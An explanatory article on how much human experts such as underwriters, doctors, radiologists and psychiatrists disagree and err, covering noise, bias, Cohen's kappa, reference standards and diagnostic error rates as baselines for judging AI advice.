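# How Much Human Experts Disagree, and What Baseline AI Advice Should Be Judged Against

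## What counts as disagreement, and what counts as error?

Experts often give different answers to the same case. Two doctors may diagnose one patient with different diseases, or two mechanics may recommend different repairs for one car. Researchers have measured such differences in medicine, insurance, the courts and several trades. Now that people take the same questions to AI systems, these measurements can also help judge the AI's answers. An AI that is wrong in one case out of ten may be better or worse than the doctor or mechanic its user would otherwise have asked. To find out, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the task used to test the AI. To build one, they must first decide what counts as disagreement and what counts as error.

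### Disagreement, inconsistency and error

Disagreement means that two experts give different answers to the same case. Experts can also disagree with themselves, by answering the same case differently on two occasions. This inconsistency should be measured separately, because differences in training or temperament can't explain it. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected examples in their book *Noise* (2021). In the excerpt printed with Marketplace's *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (2021), they report that when software developers estimated the same task on two days, their figures differed by 71% on average. Fingerprint examiners also sometimes reach a different conclusion when they see the same print again.

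An error is an answer that differs from the truth, as far as anyone can establish it. Disagreement is only loosely linked to error. Sibony points out in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. If they give the same diagnosis, both may still be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a formal logic on this asymmetry, in which disagreement rules out some combinations of scores for the two experts and complete agreement rules out none.

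The rate at which two experts disagree sets a minimum for their errors but barely limits the maximum. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans, answer yes or no on whether each shows a tumour, and differ on 10. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 10 scans, so together they have made at least 10 errors, or an average of at least 5 each. The 90 scans on which they agree could add anywhere from no errors, if both are always right, to 180, if both are always wrong. Their total is therefore between 10 and 190 errors out of 200 answers.

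This reasoning applies only to questions with one right answer. Sibony therefore defines noise as *unwanted* variability and acknowledges that variety is sometimes welcome. If two mechanics blame different parts for a single fault, at least one of them is wrong, but two financial advisers may both be giving sound advice when they recommend different portfolios to the same client.

### Bias and noise

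Many expert answers are amounts, such as a price or a length of time, and counting them as right or wrong ignores how far off they were. For amounts, statisticians split error into bias and noise. Bias is the average error of a group of judgments, and noise is the scatter among judgments that ought to be identical.

Suppose a repair takes 10 hours, and five mechanics who inspect the car beforehand estimate 7, 11, 13, 15 and 19 hours. Their errors are −3, 1, 3, 5 and 9 hours. The average error is 3 hours, and that is the bias: as a group they overestimate. Around their own average of 13 hours, the estimates scatter by −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6. The squares of those deviations average 16, and the square root, 4 hours, is the noise. The squares of the errors themselves average 25, a figure called the mean squared error, and

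mean squared error = bias² + noise², or 25 = 3² + 4².

The equation holds for any set of estimates. Each error is the bias plus that mechanic's deviation from the group average, so its square is the bias squared plus the deviation squared plus twice their product. The deviations add up to zero, so the products cancel out when the squared errors are averaged.

Bias and noise have equal weight in the formula, as Kahneman notes in Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, but they need different corrections. Averaging the five estimates gives 13 hours, which removes the scatter but leaves the 3-hour bias. Having every mechanic subtract 3 hours would remove the bias but not the scatter. A crowd's average approaches the truth only if its members share no bias.

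Noise can do harm even when it evens out. Sibony points out that doctors who diagnose the correct *number* of patients may still be treating healthy people and sending sick ones home. In an interview for Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt asked Kahneman why a convict who deserves five years should mind getting three or seven at random, since he stands to gain as much as he stands to lose. Kahneman answered that few people would take that bet, and that most regard equal treatment of equal crimes as part of justice. Levitt does have a point about the arithmetic, because squaring the errors makes a two-year error count four times as much as a one-year error, and that weighting is a choice about what matters. His objection is weaker in medicine, where one patient's unnecessary biopsy does not make up for another's missed tumour.

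Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise further, and Econlib illustrates the parts with baseball umpires. An umpire who calls the same pitch a ball one day and a strike the next shows occasion noise. Level noise arises when some umpires call more strikes than others overall. Pattern noise arises when one umpire is generous to fastballs and another to curveballs. According to the book, pattern noise is the largest part in many systems. A supervisor can correct level noise by telling the strict umpire to relax, but pattern noise has no such simple fix.

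Language models that give advice can answer the same problem differently each time, so their inconsistency needs measuring just as a person's does. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that algorithms have no noise because they give the same answer when given the same problem twice, which is true of a fixed scoring rule but not of these models. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several models had to identify the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. Each model judged the same 20 attempts three times. The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer all three times on 15 and 19 of the attempts. The other models, including GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3, did so on only 5 to 8.

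### The underwriter audit

Kahneman came to the subject through a consulting job at a large insurance company, where he ran what he later called a noise audit. The company produced realistic cases and asked its underwriters, the employees who decide what premium to charge for a risk, to each set a premium for the same cases. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade site, the exercise took place in 2015 and involved 48 underwriters.

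Kahneman also asked the company's executives how much they expected the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters to differ. As he explained to Freakonomics, the measure was the difference between the two premiums divided by their average. The usual guess was about 10%, but the actual median was 55%. Claims adjusters, who estimate what the company will have to pay out, differed by 43%, according to strategy+business's *How noisy is your company?* (2021).

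A 55% difference means, for instance, that one underwriter asks $9,500 a year and another $16,700, since the $7,200 gap is 55% of the $13,100 average. This is the gap for a typical pair, and the range across all 48 underwriters would have been wider. Insurance Thought Leadership, which quotes those prices, incorrectly describes the 55% as the gap between the high and low quotes.

In a passage quoted by Econlib, *Noise* reports that 828 executives from various industries were asked the same question and their median answer was also 10%. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that an investment firm later gave its analysts identical accounts for one company and asked them to value it, and the valuations of two analysts differed by 44% on average.

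Kahneman said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman* that experience did not reduce disagreement among underwriters. He explained in *Issues in Science and Technology* that underwriters never find out whether a premium was right, and that they grow confident by agreeing with their own past decisions, whether or not those decisions were good.

Nobody knew the correct premiums either, so the audit measured noise but not bias. It still sets a minimum for error, because the mean squared error can never be smaller than the noise squared. The money lost is much less certain. One senior executive put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Kahneman recalled a figure of probably over a billion. Both are guesses from inside one unnamed company, and the 55% also describes only that company.

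### Percent agreement and kappa

A diagnosis is usually a category, so disagreement can't be measured as a difference divided by an average. The simplest measure is instead percent agreement, the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two readers who chose their answers by tossing coins would still agree on about half the cases.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the part due to luck:

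κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain p_e by imagining that each reader tosses a weighted coin that comes up positive as often as that reader calls cases positive. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

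The agreement expected by chance depends heavily on how often each reader calls a scan positive. In both tables below, two readers agree on 90 of 100 scans. In the first, each reader calls 10 scans positive.

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: positive** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: negative** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second table, each reader calls 50 scans positive.

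| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: positive** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **A: negative** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Chance agreement is now 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

The lower kappa in the first table would matter to a patient, because reader B confirms only 5 of the 10 scans that reader A calls positive, compared with 45 of 50 in the second table. The 90% agreement in the first table comes mostly from scans that both readers found easy to call negative.

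But kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases as well as the skill of the readers. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that when nearly all the cases are alike, kappa can fall close to 0 even if readers agree on 85% of them. A kappa from a screening clinic, where disease is rare, is therefore hard to compare with one from a specialist hospital. Many papers describe kappa values in words, calling 0.44 "moderate" and 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses these labels but concedes that they are arbitrary. It is safer to report percent agreement and kappa together, along with how often each reader says yes.

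With more than two readers, researchers usually average agreement over all the pairs, so one unusual reader can lower the result. In a made-up example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. On average, a pair agrees on 73% of recordings, with a kappa of 0.45. But one obstetrician calls 60% of them abnormal, against 30 to 45% for the others. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.45 is also wide, from 0.22 to 0.67, because there are only 20 recordings.

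### Scoring against a reference standard

To determine which reader is right, a researcher needs a reference standard, because kappa cannot show this. The reference standard is the answer counted as correct when scoring an adviser, such as a biopsy result, a fault planted in a car or a panel's verdict. An adviser who answers yes or no can then be scored on sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the adviser flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the adviser clears.

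The two readers in the first table have a kappa of 0.44 whichever scans contain tumours, but their accuracy depends on which scans do. If biopsies reveal tumours in exactly the 10 scans that reader A flagged, reader A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%. Reader B has a sensitivity of 50% and, with 85 of the 90 healthy scans cleared, a specificity of 94%. If the tumours are instead in the 5 scans that both readers flagged and in 5 that neither did, both readers have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94%. If all 10 tumours are among the 85 scans that both cleared, both readers have a sensitivity of zero.

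A single accuracy figure can be just as misleading. If 10 out of 100 scans show tumours, a reader who calls every scan clear is right 90% of the time but finds no cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* recommends that researchers publish the full table of right and wrong answers, because any single number depends partly on how many of the test cases had the condition.

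Reference standards contain errors too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a review of AI systems that read electrical recordings of the heart, included studies that checked the AI against images of the heart or its arteries. It also included studies that checked the AI against a clinician's reading of the same type of recording, where "error" means disagreement with a clinician.

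An inaccurate reference label can hide large errors. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, which concerns inflammation around the root tips of teeth, cites a label with a sensitivity of only 0.27 when checked against tissue under a microscope. An AI that reproduced this label perfectly would get a perfect score while missing 73 of every 100 diseased teeth. Reporting guidelines would not catch the problem, according to the review, because they call for a description of the reference standard but not for evidence that it is independent of the image the AI reads. Judging an AI is even harder when the experts who set the reference standard disagree among themselves.

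### Four ways of measuring experts

Researchers mostly measure expert performance in one of four ways. In an audit study, a trained person poses as a customer or patient with a known problem and records the advice. In a vignette study, experts respond to a written case that stands in for a real patient or client. In a second read, another expert judges the same scan or slide, or the same expert judges it again some weeks later. In a record review, researchers examine the files of real cases.

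| Method | Disagreement between experts | One expert's inconsistency | Error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit study | Yes, if many experts get the same case | Rarely, since a repeat visit may arouse suspicion | Yes, since the visitor knows the problem | Expensive, and an actor cannot fake a tumour |
| Vignette | Yes | Yes, if experts do not recognise the repeat | Yes, if the case has a known answer | Captures what experts know more than what they do |
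| Second read | Yes | Yes, with the same reader | Only with a separate reference standard | Works only where the evidence can be stored |
| Record review | Indirectly, since each expert saw different cases | Indirectly | Yes, if later events reveal the truth | Depends on what someone wrote down |

Audit studies come closest to ordinary practice. They are especially useful for credence goods, which are services whose buyers cannot tell even afterwards whether the work was necessary or properly done. Vignettes cost far less and can cover diseases too rare to study by waiting for cases. But *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites research finding that doctors do less with real patients than they say they would on paper. It concludes that vignettes are a valid test of knowledge and a much weaker test of practice. *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes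 on reporting quality* points out that multiple-choice vignettes may overstate doctors' performance further, because the list of options can prompt the right answer.

Doctors can perform very differently in simulated and real encounters. For *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, actors posing as patients made 720 unannounced visits to primary care clinics in seven Chinese provincial capitals. At least a week later, the researchers gave the same doctors the same cases as computer simulations, though they could match only 146 pairs of scores. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.37 for taking the patient's history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. On those figures, a doctor's choice of tests in the simulation did not help predict the tests that doctor ordered in the clinic.

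Vignettes have still outperformed chart review, the obvious low-cost alternative. *Vignette Research Methodology* describes a comparison in an outpatient clinic, where Peabody and colleagues used actor patients as the standard and found that vignettes came closer to it than charts did. Charts cover real patients and sometimes show what happened to them afterwards, but *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* lists their drawbacks: someone has to find and read the files, the quality of note-taking varies greatly between countries, and doctors with sicker patients look worse unless the analyst adjusts for it. Sitting in on consultations avoids the paperwork, but doctors may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

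## How often do doctors disagree on a diagnosis or miss it?

Published rates of diagnostic error run from below 0.1% to nearly 100%. Newman-Toker, in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (2025), attributes much of that spread to what researchers count and in which patients. The lowest rate is for preventable deaths as a share of all medical visits. The highest is for errors of any kind, including very short delays, among patients whose disease has confusing symptoms. Record reviews, second opinions, written cases and visits by actors posing as patients each cover a different group of patients, so their rates can't be compared directly.

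### Record reviews

About 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, according to a widely quoted estimate by Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*. They based it mainly on one year of primary care visits in two large health systems. They defined an error as a missed opportunity, meaning that the record of an earlier visit either held enough information to suggest the right diagnosis or showed an abnormal finding that should have led the doctor to investigate further. Two reviewers judged the records independently.

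The team could not read the records of all 212,165 visits, so it focused on those where errors seemed likely. A computer search picked out visits that led to an unplanned hospital stay or another unscheduled visit within 14 days. Reviewers read samples of these and of the remaining visits, and the team scaled up the results to all the visits.

| What followed the visit | Visits | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
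|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 20.9% | 227 |
| Unscheduled visit | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 5.4% | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 2.1% | 4,104 |

The estimates add up to 5,126 errors among 81,483 patients, or 6.29%. About 80.5% of American adults seek outpatient care in a given year, so the rate among all adults is 5.06%. Two further studies, of missed bowel and lung cancers, add 0.02 percentage points.

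The 5% is a rate per adult per year. The same data give about 2.4% per visit. The estimate is less certain than the study's size suggests, because four-fifths of the estimated errors come from the 13 that reviewers found among 614 ordinary visits. If they had found 8, the national figure would have been about 3.5%, and if they had found 18, it would have been about 6.6%. Singh and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher than 5%, because doctors do not write everything down and the computer search was poor at catching rare or slowly developing diseases.

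Their lung cancer data show how much the denominator matters. Among 587 patients with lung cancer, 127 (21.6%) had a warning sign, such as an abnormal chest X-ray, that nobody acted on within seven days. As a share of all American adults, the rate is 0.013% a year.

Reviews of hospital records give somewhat higher rates. Newman-Toker describes a study by Dalal and colleagues, who examined 675 of 9,147 general medicine cases at an academic hospital in Boston. They deliberately chose suspicious cases and, after adjusting for this, estimated that 7.2% of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% a severely harmful one. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%), 43 of whom were harmed.

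The reviewers who decide what counts as an error also disagree. In the Boston study, their initial agreement (kappa) was 0.52, and it rose to 0.87 only after discussion and a panel review of borderline cases. The reference standard in such studies is therefore the opinion of experts who usually know how the case turned out.

Even specialists can confuse errors per patient with errors per visit. Newman-Toker estimates that Americans experience roughly 75 million diagnostic errors a year across all visits, using an error rate of 6.3% for primary care. But 6.3% matches Singh and colleagues' figure for errors per patient over a year. Using their rate per visit would cut the primary care part of the total by more than half.

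### Missed diagnoses and serious harm

A different kind of estimate starts with people who have a dangerous disease and asks how often doctors miss it. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, gathered miss rates for 15 diseases from clinical studies. A miss here includes a late diagnosis. Six of the diseases show how widely the rates vary:

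| Disease | Share missed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% | 1.0–2.2% |
| Sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) | 9.9% | 2.8–20.6% |
| Stroke | 17.5% | 9.5–27.3% |
| Lung cancer | 22.5% | 11.3–37.8% |
| Bulge or tear in the aorta | 35.6% | 21.0–51.7% |
| Spinal abscess | 62.1% | 54.6–69.2% |

The average across all 15 diseases, weighted by how common each is, was 11.1%. Newman-Toker attributes the low rate for heart attacks to better tests, standard procedures for chest pain, and financial and regulatory pressure on hospitals. The rate also depends on the patient's symptoms. Emergency doctors miss strokes about 14 times as often in patients with dizziness as in patients with muscle weakness.

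The team used these rates to estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans each year. For stroke, they multiplied 952,000 annual cases by the 17.5% miss rate to get 166,000 missed strokes, and multiplied the same 952,000 cases by a serious harm rate of 9.8% to get 94,000 people seriously harmed. Similar calculations for all vascular diseases, infections and cancers gave a total of 603,000 people seriously harmed. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm to those three disease groups, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to include all other diseases.

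The step from errors to harm is the weakest part of the calculation. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber point out in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (2023) that every harm rate depends on one average from five studies, 374 serious harms in 1,216 errors, or 30.8%. Two of the studies were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the disastrous ones. Two others selected records that were more likely to involve harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably biased its result downward.

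The critics also object to counting secondary diagnoses, which are conditions recorded alongside the main reason for a hospital stay. Missing one probably does less damage, and American hospitals have a financial reason to record many of them. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the estimate to 549,000, which Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues consider closer to the truth. They would also say that errors contributed to these harms rather than caused them, because a very sick patient might have died even with the right diagnosis. They still accept that errors contribute to harm in about half a million people a year.

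A 2022 report from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that 1 in 18 emergency patients receives a wrong diagnosis and that 250,000 die as a result each year. Emergency doctors reacted angrily. ACEP Now's *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023) called the analysis flawed, and ten professional organisations wrote to object, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that the national totals came from four small studies outside the United States. *Framing diagnostic error* gives the error rate as 5.7% of visits, which is not far from the rates in other settings. The death estimate is much less certain, because it extrapolates from a serious harm rate of only 0.3% to roughly 130 million visits. An earlier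 claim that medical error is America's third leading cause of death ignored the uncertainty in this kind of extrapolation, according to *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2017).

Miss rates for individual diseases are more useful than the national totals for judging an AI. An AI's miss rate on stroke patients can be compared with the 17.5%, provided the patients are similar. But miss rates don't count false alarms, so a doctor or an AI that diagnosed a stroke in every dizzy patient would appear to do very well.

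### Second opinions

Second opinions measure disagreement more directly, though the second doctor often has more time and more test results than the first. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) covers 286 patients whom primary care doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants referred to the Mayo Clinic, a large American academic medical centre, in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was the same as the referral diagnosis in 12% of cases, a more precise version of it in 66%, and distinctly different in 21%.

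Most of the changes to the 88% of original diagnoses were refinements, not corrections of mistakes. The 21% figure also doesn't apply to patients in general, because patients with an obvious diagnosis mostly stayed with their own doctor and were not in the study. Mayo Clinic said when it announced the results that doctors often suggest a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex.

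Patients who seek a second opinion themselves are also a selected group, but their first diagnosis is confirmed far more often than the 12% at the Mayo Clinic. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* found that the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57% of cases and changed it in 13 to 15%. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, the second opinion changed the diagnosis enough to alter treatment, and probably the patient's prospects, in 13 of 120 cancer cases (11%). The share ranged from 1 in 30 for bowel cancer to 5 in 30 for head and neck cancer.

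Doctors disagree more about back pain, at least in some clinics. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, an orthopaedic surgeon and a specialist in physical medicine jointly reassessed 485 patients who already had a surgeon's diagnosis. They agreed with that diagnosis in 53% of cases, and in 18% they concluded that the problem was not in the spine. However, the review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* also cites a study with 96% agreement. The gap probably reflects which patients each clinic received and how closely the two diagnoses had to match as much as it reflects the surgeons' skill.

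None of these studies had an independent way to check who was right. They assume the second opinion is better, which is reasonable when a specialist has run more tests. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study at a Swiss hospital, avoids this assumption by counting discrepancies rather than errors.

### Written cases and confidence

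When researchers use written cases, they know the correct diagnosis and can choose how hard each case is. In one online experiment, 118 general internists across the United States each diagnosed two easier cases and two harder ones. They received the information in stages, from the patient's history to definitive test results, and could request further tests or advice before seeing the definitive results. The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones. Doctors who felt more confident also requested fewer additional tests.

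Four cases are far too few to estimate how often internists are wrong in general, and another four might have produced quite different percentages. The doctors' confidence is more informative, because the same doctors rated both kinds of case. If they feel almost as sure about the cases they nearly always get wrong as about the others, their confidence is a poor guide to when patients should seek a second opinion.

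Other research has mostly found similar results. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* reviewed 77 studies and found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, whatever their experience. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others, though experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising a complex case and lowering their confidence. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that differences in trainee doctors' average accuracy accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their average confidence.

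Scores on written or filmed cases also depend on how researchers treat a doctor who offers no diagnosis. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, physicians watched videos of an actor playing patients. They correctly identified obsessive-compulsive disorder 75% of the time and food allergy 32% of the time. In the food allergy case, 61% made no diagnosis and about 7% named the wrong condition. The error rate for that case is therefore 68% or about 7%, depending on whether making no diagnosis counts as an error. In a real clinic, a doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask the patient to come back.

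### Estimating the probability of disease

Doctors often choose a treatment before they are certain of the diagnosis, so it matters how likely they think a disease is. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave 553 American primary care practitioners short descriptions of common situations and asked them to estimate the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Nearly nine in ten of the practitioners were doctors, and more than half of the 553 were still in training. A panel of physicians used published research to set reference ranges for the estimates.

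The table shows the median estimates, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Possible disease | Before test: evidence | Before test: estimate | After positive test: evidence | After positive test: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% (75–90%) | 46–65% | 95% (90–100%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% (1–10%) | 3–9% | 50% (30–80%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% (5–20%) | 2–11% | 70% (50–90%) |
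| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% (10–50%) | 0–8.3% | 80% (30–95%) |

The estimates were biased, as the typical answer was too high in every case. They were also noisy, and practitioners disagreed most after a positive mammogram or urine culture. One practitioner might tell a woman with an abnormal mammogram that she has a 30% chance of cancer and another might tell her 80%, when the evidence supports less than 10%.

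Most of the bias came from the starting estimate. The typical practitioner gave pneumonia an 80% chance before the X-ray, which is odds of 4 to 1. To update for a positive chest X-ray, one multiplies those odds by the test's likelihood ratio, about 2.57. This gives 10.3 to 1, or 91%. The practitioners' answer of 95% was close to that, so they handled the test result fairly well, but 91% is already far above the correct range of 46 to 65%.

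Doctors also misread test results for rare diseases. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The median answer was that a positive result meant a 95% chance of disease. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not.

These beliefs could lead to unnecessary treatment. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia, and 71% would have prescribed them for a man with bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The pneumonia range may be debatable, because the patient had a high fever, a cough and abnormal breath sounds, and the doctors could not examine her. The mammogram estimates are harder to justify. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis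 probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul also gave estimates higher than the evidence supports in all six situations.

### Visits by actors and undercover patients

In some audit studies, which do not rely on the doctor's notes, researchers sent real or simulated patients to doctors who did not know they were being tested. The patients had textbook signs of common diseases, such as asthma or rheumatoid arthritis, yet the doctors got the diagnosis wrong in 13 to 15% of visits. This rate is higher than the 2.4% of visits in Singh and colleagues' records partly because every undercover patient had a disease to find, whereas many ordinary visits involve no new diagnosis.

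Reviews of medical records also miss errors. Newman-Toker cites a study in which actors visited general medicine clinics as patients. From the doctors' notes, researchers could identify only 5% of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatment. At two academic hospitals, researchers who telephoned emergency patients after their visits found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as reviewers who searched records for warning signs.

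Misdiagnoses of minor illnesses are especially hard to find in records, because a patient who recovers leaves little evidence of the mistake. Newman-Toker describes a trial in which doctors misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a common cause of dizziness that usually goes away by itself.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists rarely have a biopsy or blood test to settle a diagnosis, so researchers mostly measure whether two assessments of the same patient agree. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists the symptoms required for each disorder. Before the fifth edition came out, researchers tested its criteria for a small selection of diagnoses. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that the kappa between two separate assessments for major depression was only 0.28. If each assessment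 had diagnosed depression in half the patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean the two agreed on 64% of patients, compared with 50% by chance.

Critics took this as a sign that the diagnoses were unreliable. Trials for the third and fourth editions had focused on reliability, while those for the fifth gave more attention to whether clinicians could use the criteria in practice. Some of the disagreement may also have come from the patients, who can describe their lives differently from one interview to the next.

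A standard set of questions can make diagnoses more consistent. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* gave 60 people the same interview twice. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression, 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder and 0.62 for panic disorder. For social anxiety disorder it was only 0.29, even though the two interviews agreed for 80% of people, mostly people whom neither interview diagnosed with the disorder. Of the 16 people diagnosed at least once, only 4 were diagnosed both times.

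Structured questions leave more room for judgment when parents describe a young child. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* reported kappas of 0.44 to 0.52 for agreement between raters on types of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and on oppositional defiant disorder in 129 preschool children. These figures come from different kinds of people and interviews, so they don't show which disorders are harder to diagnose.

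### How 5% and 50% can both be correct

Doctors who misdiagnose about 5% of all their patients can misdiagnose 50% of the difficult ones. A summary of *Types and origins of diagnostic errors in primary care settings* by Singh, Giardina and Meyer (2013) mentions a survey in which primary care doctors considered about 5% of their patients diagnostic challenges. At that rate, a practice with 1,000 patients would have 50 challenging ones. If its doctors misdiagnosed half of those 50 and 2.5% of the other 950, they would make 25 and about 24 errors respectively, for an overall error rate of 4.9%.

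Different definitions of an error can create an equally large gap in error rates for the same patients. Newman-Toker reports that researchers studying delayed cancer diagnosis can find error rates above 50% if they count short delays, such as those of less than a month, and below 10% if they count only long ones, such as those of more than six months.

An AI tested on difficult cases should therefore be compared with doctors working on the same cases and scored by the same rules. If an AI misdiagnoses 40% of the 50 difficult patients in the imaginary practice, it does better than the doctors, who misdiagnose 50% of them, even though its error rate is eight times the familiar 5%.

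The AI may still make more errors than the doctors across the whole practice, even though it makes fewer on the difficult cases. If it also misdiagnoses 4% of the 950 ordinary patients, it makes 20 + 38 = 58 errors in total, compared with the doctors' 49.

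## How much do radiologists and pathologists differ on the same images?

Medical images give the cleanest evidence of how much experts disagree, because a stored scan or tissue slide does not change between readings. Researchers have run many second-read studies with radiologists, who interpret scans, and pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that most other specialties leave less behind to re-examine, so there is less research on their errors. The large number of studies on radiologists' errors doesn't mean that they make more of them.

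### Why error rates of 4% and 30% are both common

The radiologist L. Henry Garland published an early study of 5,000 chest X-rays in 1959. Different readers disagreed on 30% of the films, and individual readers contradicted their own earlier reading on 21%, according to *Let us talk about mistakes*. Later studies that re-examined old scans also found error rates averaging about 30%, but the usual estimate of the error rate in radiologists' daily work is 3 to 5%.

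Much of the gap between reported error rates comes from whether films of healthy patients are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives Garland's error rate as 33%, but only for films that contained an abnormality. If 12 of every 100 films show an abnormality, a radiologist who misses a third of those and raises no false alarms makes 4 errors per 100 films.

Hindsight also helps researchers find missed cancers in old scans. Brady cites a review of earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they did not know the outcome, and in 75% when they did.

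The rate also depends on who does the checking. When specialists in brain and nerve imaging reread scans that general radiologists had reported, they found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. Rosenkrantz and Bansal (2016) found an error rate of about 0.5% in *Diagnostic errors in abdominopelvic CT interpretation*, but they counted only errors that someone had noticed and corrected in a note added to the report.

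In one study of emergency X-rays that Brady lists, two readers had a major disagreement on 5 to 9% of films, and the estimated error rate for each reader was 3 to 6%. At least one reader is wrong in each disagreement, so the disagreements alone imply an average error rate of at least 2.5 to 4.5% per reader. The estimate is only slightly higher, which implies that both readers were wrong on few films.

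### One reader twice, one patient at ten centres

In one small study of CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images), radiologists disagreed with their own earlier reports about as often as with their colleagues'. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written themselves. According to Brady, their new readings differed in a major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. With so few scans, the 6-point gap could easily be chance. But if most disagreement came from lasting differences between radiologists, the new readings should have matched their own reports much better than their colleagues'.

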